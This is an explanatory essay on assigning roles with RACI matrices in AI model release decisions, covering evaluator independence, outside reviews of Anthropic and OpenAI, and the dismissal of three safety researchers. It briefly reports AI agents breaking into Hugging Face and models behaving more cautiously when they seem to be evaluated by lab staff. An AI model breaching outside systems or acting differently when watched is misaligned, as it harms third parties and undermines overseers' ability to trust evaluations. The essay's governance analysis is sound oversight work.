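# Who evaluates, who accepts the remaining risk and who decides when an AI model is released: assigning the roles with a RACI matrix

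## What a RACI matrix assigns and what is decided when a model is released

A RACI matrix is a table that project managers use to divide up work. Its rows list tasks or decisions, and its columns list roles. Each cell is either empty or holds one of four letters: R for Responsible, A for Accountable, C for Consulted or I for Informed. The matrix helps most when several departments are involved in the same work and each could reasonably believe that another is in charge of it.

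Releasing an AI model is work of that kind. Before a company offers a new model to the public, somebody has to judge whether the tests were sound, whether the safeguards (refusal training, filters, access limits, monitoring) are sufficient and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and decide whether to go ahead. Different people have the knowledge needed for these judgements, and some of them have much more to gain from a launch than others.

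### The four letters and the rule of one A

*Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a short guide for managers by Smith and Erwin, calls the R "the doer". Several people may share an R. The A is the person who ultimately answers for the task and can say yes or no to it. The C is someone, usually a specialist, whom the team must ask before the decision, and the I is someone whom the team must tell afterwards. The Association of American Medical Colleges uses nearly the same definitions in its *Roles and Responsibilities Charting Definitions*, and adds that the R is "on the line if nothing happens" and that a C has no veto.

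A small example, for an update to a chatbot that people ask about their health:

| Task | Evaluator | ML engineer | Product manager | Safety director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's answers to medical questions | R | C | I | A |
| Retrain the model to correct its faults | C | R | A | I |
| Write the notice to users about its limits | C | C | R | A |

In the last row, the product manager drafts the notice and the safety director approves or rejects it. The product manager must first consult the evaluator, who tests the model, and the machine-learning (ML) engineer, who trains it.

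Smith and Erwin advise managers to fill in the Rs first, then the A, then the Cs and Is. They prefer listing roles rather than people's names, so that the chart stays valid even if everyone in those roles is replaced.

The format is older than the acronym RACI. Gilmore and Nelson's *Responsibility Charting in Corrections*, an article from the late 1970s on prison and probation services, traces it to a 1950s magazine piece on the "linear responsibility chart". The article also shows why organisations use such charts. Michigan's corrections department had split its field services into three regions in 1976, and its managers then voted privately on who did what in 35 kinds of decision. Ten of them thought the central office had to approve the signing of leases, although the reorganisation was supposed to move such decisions to the regions. After an open discussion, the group gave the central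 office no role in that decision.

In Gilmore and Nelson's chart, the A stood for "approve" and marked anyone who could sign off on a decision or veto it. A row could hold several As, but they warned against this because blame is easy to shift when many people sign. Smith and Erwin turned the warning into their first rule, that every row has exactly one A. They considered a row with no A just as bad, because nobody suffers any consequence when the job goes undone.

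Gilmore and Nelson also distinguish two kinds of error. The A answers for errors of commission, meaning bad decisions. The R answers for errors of omission, and also for bad decisions the A made by following the R's recommendation. An executive who launches an AI model despite an alarming test result has made an error of commission. If the evaluation team never ran the test, it has made an error of omission, and an executive who reads a report that shows no problems may have no way of noticing.

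### Three meanings of "accountable"

People use the word for at least three things. The first is authority to settle the matter. The second is answerability, which means having to explain the result to a superior and taking the consequences inside the organisation. The third is legal liability, which means a court or regulator can impose a penalty or order compensation.

Authority, answerability and liability often fall to different people or entities. In a typical company, a product manager might have the authority to release a model, the chief executive would answer to the board if it caused a disaster, and the company itself would be the defendant in a lawsuit. A RACI matrix can assign authority and answerability, because both are internal matters, but it cannot assign liability. Writing an A beside someone's job title does not exempt the company from a statute, although a court may well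 treat the matrix as evidence of who knew what.

The A in a release matrix should mean both authority and answerability. Smith and Erwin insist that authority must accompany accountability. A safety lead who takes the blame for a launch she had no power to stop has accountability without authority. The reverse happens when a committee approves a release and no member has to explain it. Rudzicz (2025) offers a quick test in *Responsible AI by Design*, a set of university course notes. If nobody can put one name beside a consequential decision, the organisation has a governance process but no accountability. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a governance council that can recommend but not decide "is a committee". On a RACI chart, such a council should get a C, for consulted.

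### From training to monitoring

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides risk management into three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. It acknowledges that these stages are not cleanly separate in practice, since tests before release predict behaviour in use rather poorly. A sequence of eight smaller steps is more practical for assigning roles.

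Engineers first choose the data and train a model whose abilities nobody yet fully knows. Very often, the next step is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff start to use the model, for instance to write code or do research. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the most advanced systems often reach staff before anyone else, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public releases.

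Internal deployment is easy to leave off a RACI chart because it does not feel like a release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a public model misbehaves, people see it and companies often respond with improvements, whereas an internal model faces no such outside accountability. It adds that most legal duties begin only when a system is released outside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a team of technical and governance staff to supervise internal use, and a board, possibly of independent experts, to oversee the team. With or without these groups, the decision to let staff use a new model needs its own row near the top of the chart, with its own A.

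Evaluation and safeguards come next, in a loop. Evaluators measure what the model can do and how it behaves, engineers add safeguards, and evaluators test again. Ziosi and colleagues take this retest from ordinary risk-management standards. If the risk is still unacceptable after the retest, the developer has to add further safeguards, halt the deployment or, for a model already on the market, recall it. If a chart lists "evaluation" only once, before "safeguards", nobody is in charge of the retest.

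The risk that remains after the loop is the residual risk. Someone with the authority to accept it must do so on the record or decline. The go/no-go decision comes next and has four possible outcomes: release, release with conditions, hold, or refuse.

Most releases can be limited in some way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the manner of release as a way to manage risk, with examples such as staged release to a limited group, access through a controlled online service, and licences that forbid certain uses. Each time a staged release is extended to more users, someone has to make another, smaller go/no-go decision. If the RACI matrix has no row for that decision, people tend to treat approval for a thousand testers as approval for everyone.

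Monitoring comes last and has no end date. It reduces little risk by itself. Ziosi and colleagues describe its main function as detection and escalation, and its value depends on whether a warning reliably leads to human review, tighter access or a rollback. A named person therefore needs the authority to withdraw the model at any hour.

### Why "release the model" takes four rows

Rudzicz's course notes include a starter RACI chart for the life of an AI system, with a single row for deployment. In that row, the product owner is accountable, platform engineers are responsible, security and legal staff are consulted, and the board and executives are informed. This is sensible for his example, a chatbot that answers students' questions, but a single row combines too many different judgements for a model that might help someone break into a hospital's computers.

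| Decision | The question | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of the evaluation | Did the tests look for the right dangers, hard enough, on the version that will ship? | Test plans, logs, the effort and access the testers had |
| Sufficiency of the safeguards | Do the safeguards bring each danger down to the level the company has set? | Attacks on the model with its safeguards in place |
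| Acceptance of residual risk | Is the remaining risk tolerable, given who would suffer the harm and who gets the benefit? | A written statement of the risk, and a judgement of value |
| Permission to launch | Should this model go to these users now, and on what conditions? | The three answers above, plus law, security, staffing and timing |

The answers to these questions can differ. An excellent evaluation may uncover a severe danger that the safeguards do not contain, so the evaluation was done well but the remaining risk is unacceptable. A hasty evaluation may find nothing, and if the matrix had only a single "release" row, people would treat the lack of findings as approval. Engineers who show that their filters stop 99 attacks in 100 have done their job well, but they have no special standing to say whether the hundredth attack is tolerable. An executive can also accept the risk and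 still delay the launch because the incident team is short of people or a regulator has not yet replied.

Existing policies only partly separate the decisions made at release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, which requires the staff's recommendation to make three separate points: safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, the added benefits outweigh the residual risk, and the model can be released securely. Executive officers or their delegates then approve or reject the recommendation as a whole. If the finding that the benefits outweigh the residual risk later proves wrong, it is hard to say who made it.

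Another reason to give risk acceptance its own row is that someone has to consider the risks together, and an evaluator who specialises in biology or computer intrusion is badly placed to do so. Ziosi and colleagues, who discuss acceptance and deployment separately, found that under their frameworks, companies tend to accept risks one at a time and rarely specify how the risks add up, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

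Four rows mean four signatures and more delay, so a company can reasonably use a shorter chart for a minor update. The risk that people will use the extra signatures to avoid responsibility is a smaller concern, because Gilmore and Nelson objected to several people signing the same decision, and here each of the four signs a different one. The chart also stays manageable, since Smith and Erwin consider ten to twenty-five activities normal.

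### Who takes part, what they know and what they gain

A risk owner is the named person who must manage a specific risk and report on it. The sign-off authority is the person or body that must approve a release, usually a senior executive or a small group of executives.

| Role | What they know | What a launch brings them |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | What the tests found, what they left out, how hard the team tried | Little directly; as an employee, a share in the company's success |
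| ML engineer | The training data, the model's quirks, which fixes are fragile | Credit for the model, and an end to the rework |
| Product manager | Customers, rivals, dates, expected revenue | Targets met, often a bonus or a promotion |
| Risk owner | One risk in depth, and the state of its controls | Much if the post sits in a product team, little if it sits in a risk department |
| Sign-off authority | A summary of everything above, plus strategy and finances | Revenue and market position, against blame if the release goes badly |
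| Board | Mostly what the executives choose to bring to it | A rise in the company's value |
| Internal audit | Whether people followed the procedure and whether the records are sound | Almost nothing |
| Outside reviewer | Methods and comparisons from elsewhere; as much of this model as the company shows | Nothing from the launch itself, though future contracts may depend on goodwill |

The people at the top of the table know the model's faults in detail, while those with the authority to launch it are further down and gain from launching. The product manager has the strongest interest in approval and, in many companies, is also the person accountable (A) for the decision. Evaluators have an interest too, particularly where staff own shares, so the independence of the evaluation needs separate protection.

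Companies often arrange these roles in three "lines", an idea from financial risk control. In Rudzicz's summary, the first line (the teams that build and run the system) owns the risk, the second (risk and compliance staff) challenges, and the third (internal audit) verifies. His auditors ask whether they can reproduce the evaluation, whether the logs show who changed what, and whether anyone has practised a rollback in the past six months.

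The outside reviewer is the hardest role to place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a RACI chart in which the external layer is neither accountable for nor consulted on anything, although every record is ultimately addressed to it. A reviewer who is only informed (I) learns of the decision too late to affect it. A company that wants to use an outside reviewer's knowledge should at least consult them (C) on the evaluation and the safeguards.

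### The missing letter for a veto

RACI's main weakness in safety work comes from the rule that only one person can be accountable (A). Everyone else who has a view is consulted (C), and the accountable person can listen to them and then ignore their advice. No letter means "the release cannot proceed without this person's agreement". The chart of the 1970s could show this with a second A, but the one-A rule removed that option when it fixed the problem of blame.

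McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* makes a different complaint, that the letters leave it unclear who decides, so too many people end up with a vote or a veto. Both complaints arise because the letters describe involvement in a task and were never precise about who has the power to say no. Several variants of RACI try to fix this.

| Scheme | What the letters stand for | Who decides | Required agreement |
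|---|---|---|---|
| RACI | Responsible, Accountable, Consulted, Informed | The A | None |
| RASCI | The same, plus Support | The A | None |
| DACI | Driver, Approver, Contributor, Informed | The Approver | Only by naming several Approvers |
| RAPID | Recommend, Agree, Perform, Input, Decide | The D | The Agree role, with a doubt about overrides |

RASCI helps with workload because it distinguishes the person who leads a task from those who support it, but it doesn't add a role with a veto. DACI identifies the decision-maker more clearly, with a Driver who moves the work forward and an Approver who makes the decision. A safety team that objected to a release would be a Contributor, with no more power than a Consulted party in RACI.

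RAPID, from the consultancy Bain & Company, comes closest, but published accounts of it differ on the Agree role. Three Bain partners, Blenko, Mankins and Rogers, wrote in Forbes that people in this role, such as executives with legal or regulatory duties, must sign off before a recommendation can move forward. According to Bain & Company's *RAPID® Decision Making*, however, the decider makes the final call if the recommender and the agreeing party cannot reconcile their views. A company that adopts RAPID for model releases should write down, before the first dispute, whether Agree means a veto or only a guaranteed hearing.

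McKinsey's own replacement for RACI, DARE (deciders, advisors, recommenders, execution stakeholders), instead bars advisors from delaying a decision by asking for more data or analysis. That rule may suit a product roadmap, but it is badly suited to a model release, because the most valuable thing an evaluator can say is often that the model has not been tested enough.

A company can also keep RACI and add a column for stop authority, the power to halt a release but not to approve one. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for organisations that run on AI agents, includes a similar power, a global emergency stop outside the normal chain of authorisation. It also requires two people to sign a policy personally before it takes effect. A second signature works differently from a stop column because it holds up a launch until somebody agrees,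 while a stop column lets the launch go ahead unless somebody objects.

The added column is therefore enough when its holder is certain to see the evidence in time and the danger is that colleagues will overrule a known objection. Someone else must decide whether to lift the stop, or the person whose launch was blocked could simply resume it. The column is not enough when the danger is that nobody will review the evidence. If a safety lead already has 40 files to review and never opens the next one, that model is released and there is no decision from her in the records.

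In that case the company needs to require agreement before launch, and the simplest way to do that in RACI is to add a row. If the head of evaluation holds the A for the adequacy of the evaluation, and the launch decision cannot begin until they approve it, they can veto a launch with poor tests. Each row still has one A. The four-way split of "release the model" therefore provides most of what the missing letter would have.

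This assumes that people follow the chart. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes an executive team that assigned roles for a decision and then debated it with all 12 members in the final meeting. The article warns that RACI, RAPID and DARE often produce only a document.

### A published example: the HADA loan matrix

Few complete RACI charts for AI systems have been published. *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) includes one for a model that decides on short-term bank loans. The paper presents HADA, a prototype software layer through which bank staff and customers question and steer the loan model in ordinary language. The chart covers eight activities, and the holders of A and R are as follows.

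| Activity | Accountable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the bank's quarterly targets | Chief credit officer | Chief credit officer |
| Setting the model's optimisation target | Chief credit officer | Business manager |
| Optimising the model | Data scientist | Data scientist |
| Approving deployment | Business manager | Business manager |
| Individual loan decision | Business manager | HADA software |
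| Auditing a loan decision | Audit manager | Audit manager |
| Handling an ethics concern | Value and ethics manager | Value and ethics manager |
| Creating work assignments | HADA software | HADA software |

In six of the eight rows, the same role is both responsible (R) and accountable (A). RACI permits this, and it saves time for routine work. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, who present the chart as one of many possible illustrations, describe it as a deliberate segregation of duties. The chart does separate duties between rows, but not within the deployment row, where the business manager both carries out the approval and answers for it. The new model should also improve her own performance target. The data scientist is consulted, and the audit manager and the ethics manager are informed after the model goes live.

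The paper's scripted demonstration shows the consequence. A data scientist adds the applicant's ZIP code to the model because it cuts expected losses, and asks for the approval request to mention the gain, which "should accelerate sign-off". The software lets the business manager choose between immediate deployment and further manual checks. She wants to act fast, so she approves immediate deployment. The ethics manager looks at the model only after a customer complains that ZIP codes can stand in for income or ethnicity, then flags the attribute as sensitive and has the model retrained without it. Nobody in the story breaks a rule. The script required the flaw to be missed, so the demonstration doesn't show how often real banks make this mistake.

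A stop column would probably not have helped. The bank's list of sensitive attributes did not include ZIP code, and the ethics manager had no reason to object to a model she had not seen. If the matrix had included a separate row for the adequacy of the evaluation, with someone outside the business unit accountable (A), somebody else would have seen the new feature before launch.

The chart has two further faults. First, the paper says elsewhere that the chief credit officer has the final sign-off on new deployments, but on the RACI chart that officer is only informed of them, so two managers could each believe that the other decided. Second, the last row makes the software accountable for its own work. The stakes are low because the work is opening tickets, but a program cannot answer to a superior or be dismissed. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) puts responsibility for what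 AI systems do on people and organisations, and McDaniel (2026), writing for the research firm Gartner, advises companies to look for repetitive digital tasks among the Rs and to train the managers who hold the As. HADA can keep the R for its tickets, but the A should go to whichever manager has the power to switch it off.

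## Assigning the evaluation and keeping it independent

The evaluation supplies the evidence for every later decision, so the matrix has to protect it from people who want a particular answer. The work includes designing the tests, running them, judging whether they were sufficient, and controlling the wording of the report. If one person does all four, she judges whether her own tests were sufficient.

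| Task | Lead evaluator | Second reviewer | ML engineer | Product manager | Head of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the tests | R, A | C | C | C | I |
| Run the tests | R, A | I | C | I | I |
| Judge whether the tests suffice | C | R | C | I | A |
| Finalise or change the report | R | C | C | I | A |

The lead evaluator specialises in one danger, such as computer intrusion. She consults the product manager on the evaluation's design because he knows who will use the model and for what. She also consults the ML engineer, who knows which version will ship and how to get the best performance out of it. If the testers set the model up badly, it looks safer than it is.

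In the third row, the R moves to a second reviewer, who neither designed nor ran the tests and may come from outside the company. The head of evaluation then approves or rejects the evaluation. In the last row, the engineer may point out factual errors. People who dispute a finding can attach a written comment but cannot edit the finding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, divides the work differently. In-house experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. Anyone who wants to launch a model has a reason to find the assessment adequate, so it is better for different people to make these two decisions.

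### Inside the product team, beside it or outside the company

Evaluators inside the product team have the best access. They can test each checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) the day it appears, and they know whom to ask about an odd result. But they report to the manager whose targets depend on the launch, and a finding that delays the release creates problems for their colleagues.

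A separate internal team can have the same access if the company's rules guarantee it, and the team's manager is not responsible for the product. But the team still depends on the company's success, and the chief executive can cut its budget.

Outside evaluators gain the least from a launch, but they have to negotiate for all their access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined scheming, offensive hacking and planning biology lab work, among other things. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates.

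Even so, external evaluators used to do much of their testing on the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive or undermine the people who oversee them, points out that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its public release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. The paper's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint would have missed it when it began.

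One solution is to review the company rather than the release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the review to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. The companies approved which private information METR could disclose.

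Apollo's solution is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with an employee's access. This improves access but reduces independence somewhat. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

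A company large enough to afford it should use all three groups, each for a different purpose. The product team's own tests help engineers find faults early, but the company should not use them as the evidence for release. The separate internal team produces that evidence, and the outsiders check it.

### The three lines model

The three lines of risk control (builders, risk staff and internal audit) are a standard way to arrange such groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version, the Three Lines Model, in 2020. Independence depends mostly on whom each line answers to. Risk staff challenge the builders but still answer to management. Internal auditors report to the board, so an executive cannot easily suppress their findings.

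In an AI company, the ML engineers and the product manager belong to the first line, and the head of evaluation belongs to the second. Outside reviewers belong to none of the three lines.

The division carries over well, but safety teams often build safeguards as well as test them. A team that has built a filter is the first line for that filter, whatever the team is called, so someone else has to challenge its claim that the filter works.

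An auditor who checks only procedure can also miss a worthless test. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and its policy limits this review to procedure rather than substance. The reviewers could truthfully report that the company ran every test on schedule, even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything.

### Effective challenge in banks

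Banks have a more demanding standard for the second line. They use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risks, known as SR 11-7. Its central idea is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI, but the 2011 text is still a useful statement of the idea.

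Under SR 11-7, the developers document the model's purpose, data and assumptions, and test the model. Validators with no stake in the outcome then examine whether the design makes sense. They may rely on some of the developers' tests if someone independent reviews those tests critically. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it and compares its forecasts with what happened. If the validators find a serious fault, the bank corrects the model or restricts its use. Internal audit checks that this process works but does not repeat it.

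The guidance names three conditions for an effective challenge:

- **Incentives.** The challengers stand apart from development, and their pay does not reward approval.
- **Competence.** They understand the model well enough to criticise it.
- **Influence.** They have explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management, so that their criticism leads to changes.

All three conditions apply to AI evaluators, so moving evaluators further from the product team is not enough. Evaluators who sit beside the engineers may have a bonus that depends on the launch, but they may also have plenty of influence, which an outside reviewer with good incentives may lack.

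The comparison with actual outcomes is much harder to apply to general-purpose AI models. A bank learns within a few years how many borrowers defaulted, but an AI company hopes its model never helps anyone make a biological weapon, so it may never have comparable data on that risk. A loan model also has one stated purpose, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes that no validator listed.

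Advanced AI models can also react to who is evaluating them, which a loan model doesn't do. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave advanced models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but this sign has disappeared in newer models.

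In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Companies make few standardised claims that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Bank validators work from established techniques, but for AI, the judgement that the tests suffice depends much more on the person making it, so that person's independence matters more.

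### Six tests of independence

Independence has several parts, and an evaluator can have one without the others.

| Test | What to ask | A clear failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who can overrule or reassign the evaluator? | The manager who owns the launch date |
| Pay | Does a favourable finding bring the evaluator money? | A bonus for shipping, or a contract that depends on goodwill |
| Publication | Who can edit, delay or block the findings? | The developer has an unrestricted veto |
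| Access | Can the evaluator see the models, records and staff that the question requires? | The developer chooses every transcript |
| Time | Do the findings arrive while the decision is still open? | The report follows the launch |
| Dismissal | What happens to someone who reports bad news? | The criticised executive can dismiss her alone |

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy has good rules against financial conflicts of interest among outside reviewers. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The same applies to the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation, who also must not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. The policy also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" leaves a gap, because a firm that earned nine tenths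 of its income from AI labs could still qualify.

Anthropic's management chooses the reviewers after consulting the board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The reviewers receive the whole risk report, except for what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold, and some answers to follow-up questions. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. This arrangement gives them good access to the company's argument, but the company still wrote it.

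Timing is the weakest part. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewers get it within a week of that submission and then have 30 days to comment. Because the reports come out every three to six months and mostly cover models already in use, a reviewer who finds a serious flaw is usually too late to influence the last decision, but can still influence the next. Anthropic says it will try to work towards completing the outside review before the board and the trust conduct theirs.

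The review is also compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and redactions have removed important information from the public report. The company itself judges whether the threshold has been crossed. However, the trust can request a review at any time, and Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not require.

The policy promises protection from retaliation to staff who report breaches. They can report to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct go to a board member. Section 3.6 contains no similar protection for an outside reviewer whom the company declines to invite again.

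### METR's October review and the withheld examples

On 20 October 2026, METR published an outside review of one part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that there was little risk that the company's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Their best guess was that the claim was right as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

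They were much more critical of the evidence, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that the company had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

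The review shows that the tests can give conflicting results. The reviewers came from a separate organisation and saw material that the public did not, but they worked only from the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part, a much broader power than section 3.6 of its policy gives it. It redacted nothing, and according to Jurkovic and colleagues, its feedback led to minor changes of wording and method but changed none of the conclusions.

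This is reassuring about that one review. But a veto can affect a review without being used. Reviewers who know about it may soften their wording in advance, and no statement about redactions would reveal that. A company that wants outside findings to be taken seriously should give up the veto and keep only a right to remove specified kinds of secrets.

Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

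### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's seven principles for outside assessors, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, conversations with employees, disputes and publication.

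Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain those assessors' own terms. For the other two assessors, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description.

| Assessor | Subject | Scope and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
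| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; a public report on released models only |

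Transluce's pay terms support its independence, because it accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desk space. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing such an offer is some evidence of independence, but a team whose main readers are the developer's own researchers is closer to the first line than to an outside check.

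OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce can also disclose whether restrictions meaningfully affected its findings.

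Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will therefore learn about risks from internal use that the public will not, so any pressure to act on them has to come from the committee.

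Access has caused the most argument. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more material, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

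Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about his manager's conduct is unlikely to come forward on those terms.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A few weeks later, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That scope would be too narrow to answer Apollo's question, which concerns training, testing and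 internal use together.

The agreements do let Transluce appeal beyond management, a protection that outside evaluators often lack. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In early October 2026, between Altman's promise and the four agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

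OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny this and say they do not believe they ever dealt with outside parties beyond the mandates of their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with two co-authors, gives more of their side. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because an IT error had given her access to it, and had reported this within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

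Koch helps AI whistleblowers and publicly criticizes OpenAI. He says the company repeated its accusation without offering further evidence. The public statements do not show who is right, because "speaking too much" to evaluators could mean leaking sensitive information, which a company has good reasons to punish, or doing the job thoroughly.

The dispute does expose a gap in the usual protection from dismissal, which covers only the evaluator. An outside evaluator also depends on employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. If those employees fear for their jobs, the evaluator gets less access, even under the same contract. A company can reduce the problem by writing down what its contact staff may share and by requiring a board committee's consent before it dismisses one of them for sharing too much. The committee would be accountable (A) for that decision, and the executives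 whose work was under review would be consulted (C).

### Whether outsiders know enough to judge

A common objection to outside evaluation is that outsiders understand too little of the system. Chiodo wants more auditing but shares this concern. He argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, and that documents are useless, however many there are, if the auditors cannot talk to people. Independence doesn't make up for a lack of understanding, and an uninformed challenge would not count as effective under SR 11-7.

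Anthropic answers that the company can close much of the gap. It requires evaluators to be independent and expert in how tests go wrong, and it gives them deep access because some relevant information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. In the EconoTimes report on METR's access, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, adds that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

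A second METR review supports Anthropic's answer. Anthropic shared the private report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

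*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number but made the threshold seem further away than it was. Pointing this out took outsiders who had the figures and the skill to use them.

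The objection therefore justifies giving outsiders more access and time, but not leaving them out. Insiders do not have settled methods either, as Cotra's criticism implies. She argues for making the evidence itself public where possible, so that the judgement does not depend on a handful of reviewers.

### Responsible for the evidence, never accountable for the launch

Evaluators should be responsible (R) for the evidence but never accountable (A) for the launch. An evaluator knows what the tests found, but has no special knowledge of the benefits, the legal position or how much risk the public should bear. Making her accountable for the launch would also damage her independence. If she approved a release and later found that the model was dangerous, the finding would count against her own decision, so she would have a reason not to look. Everyone who wanted the launch would also pressure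 her.

The head of evaluation can still be accountable (A) for the adequacy of the tests, and can stop a launch by refusing to approve them. Once the tests are adequate, that person can no longer block the launch, and someone else has to decide what to do about any serious danger the tests find.

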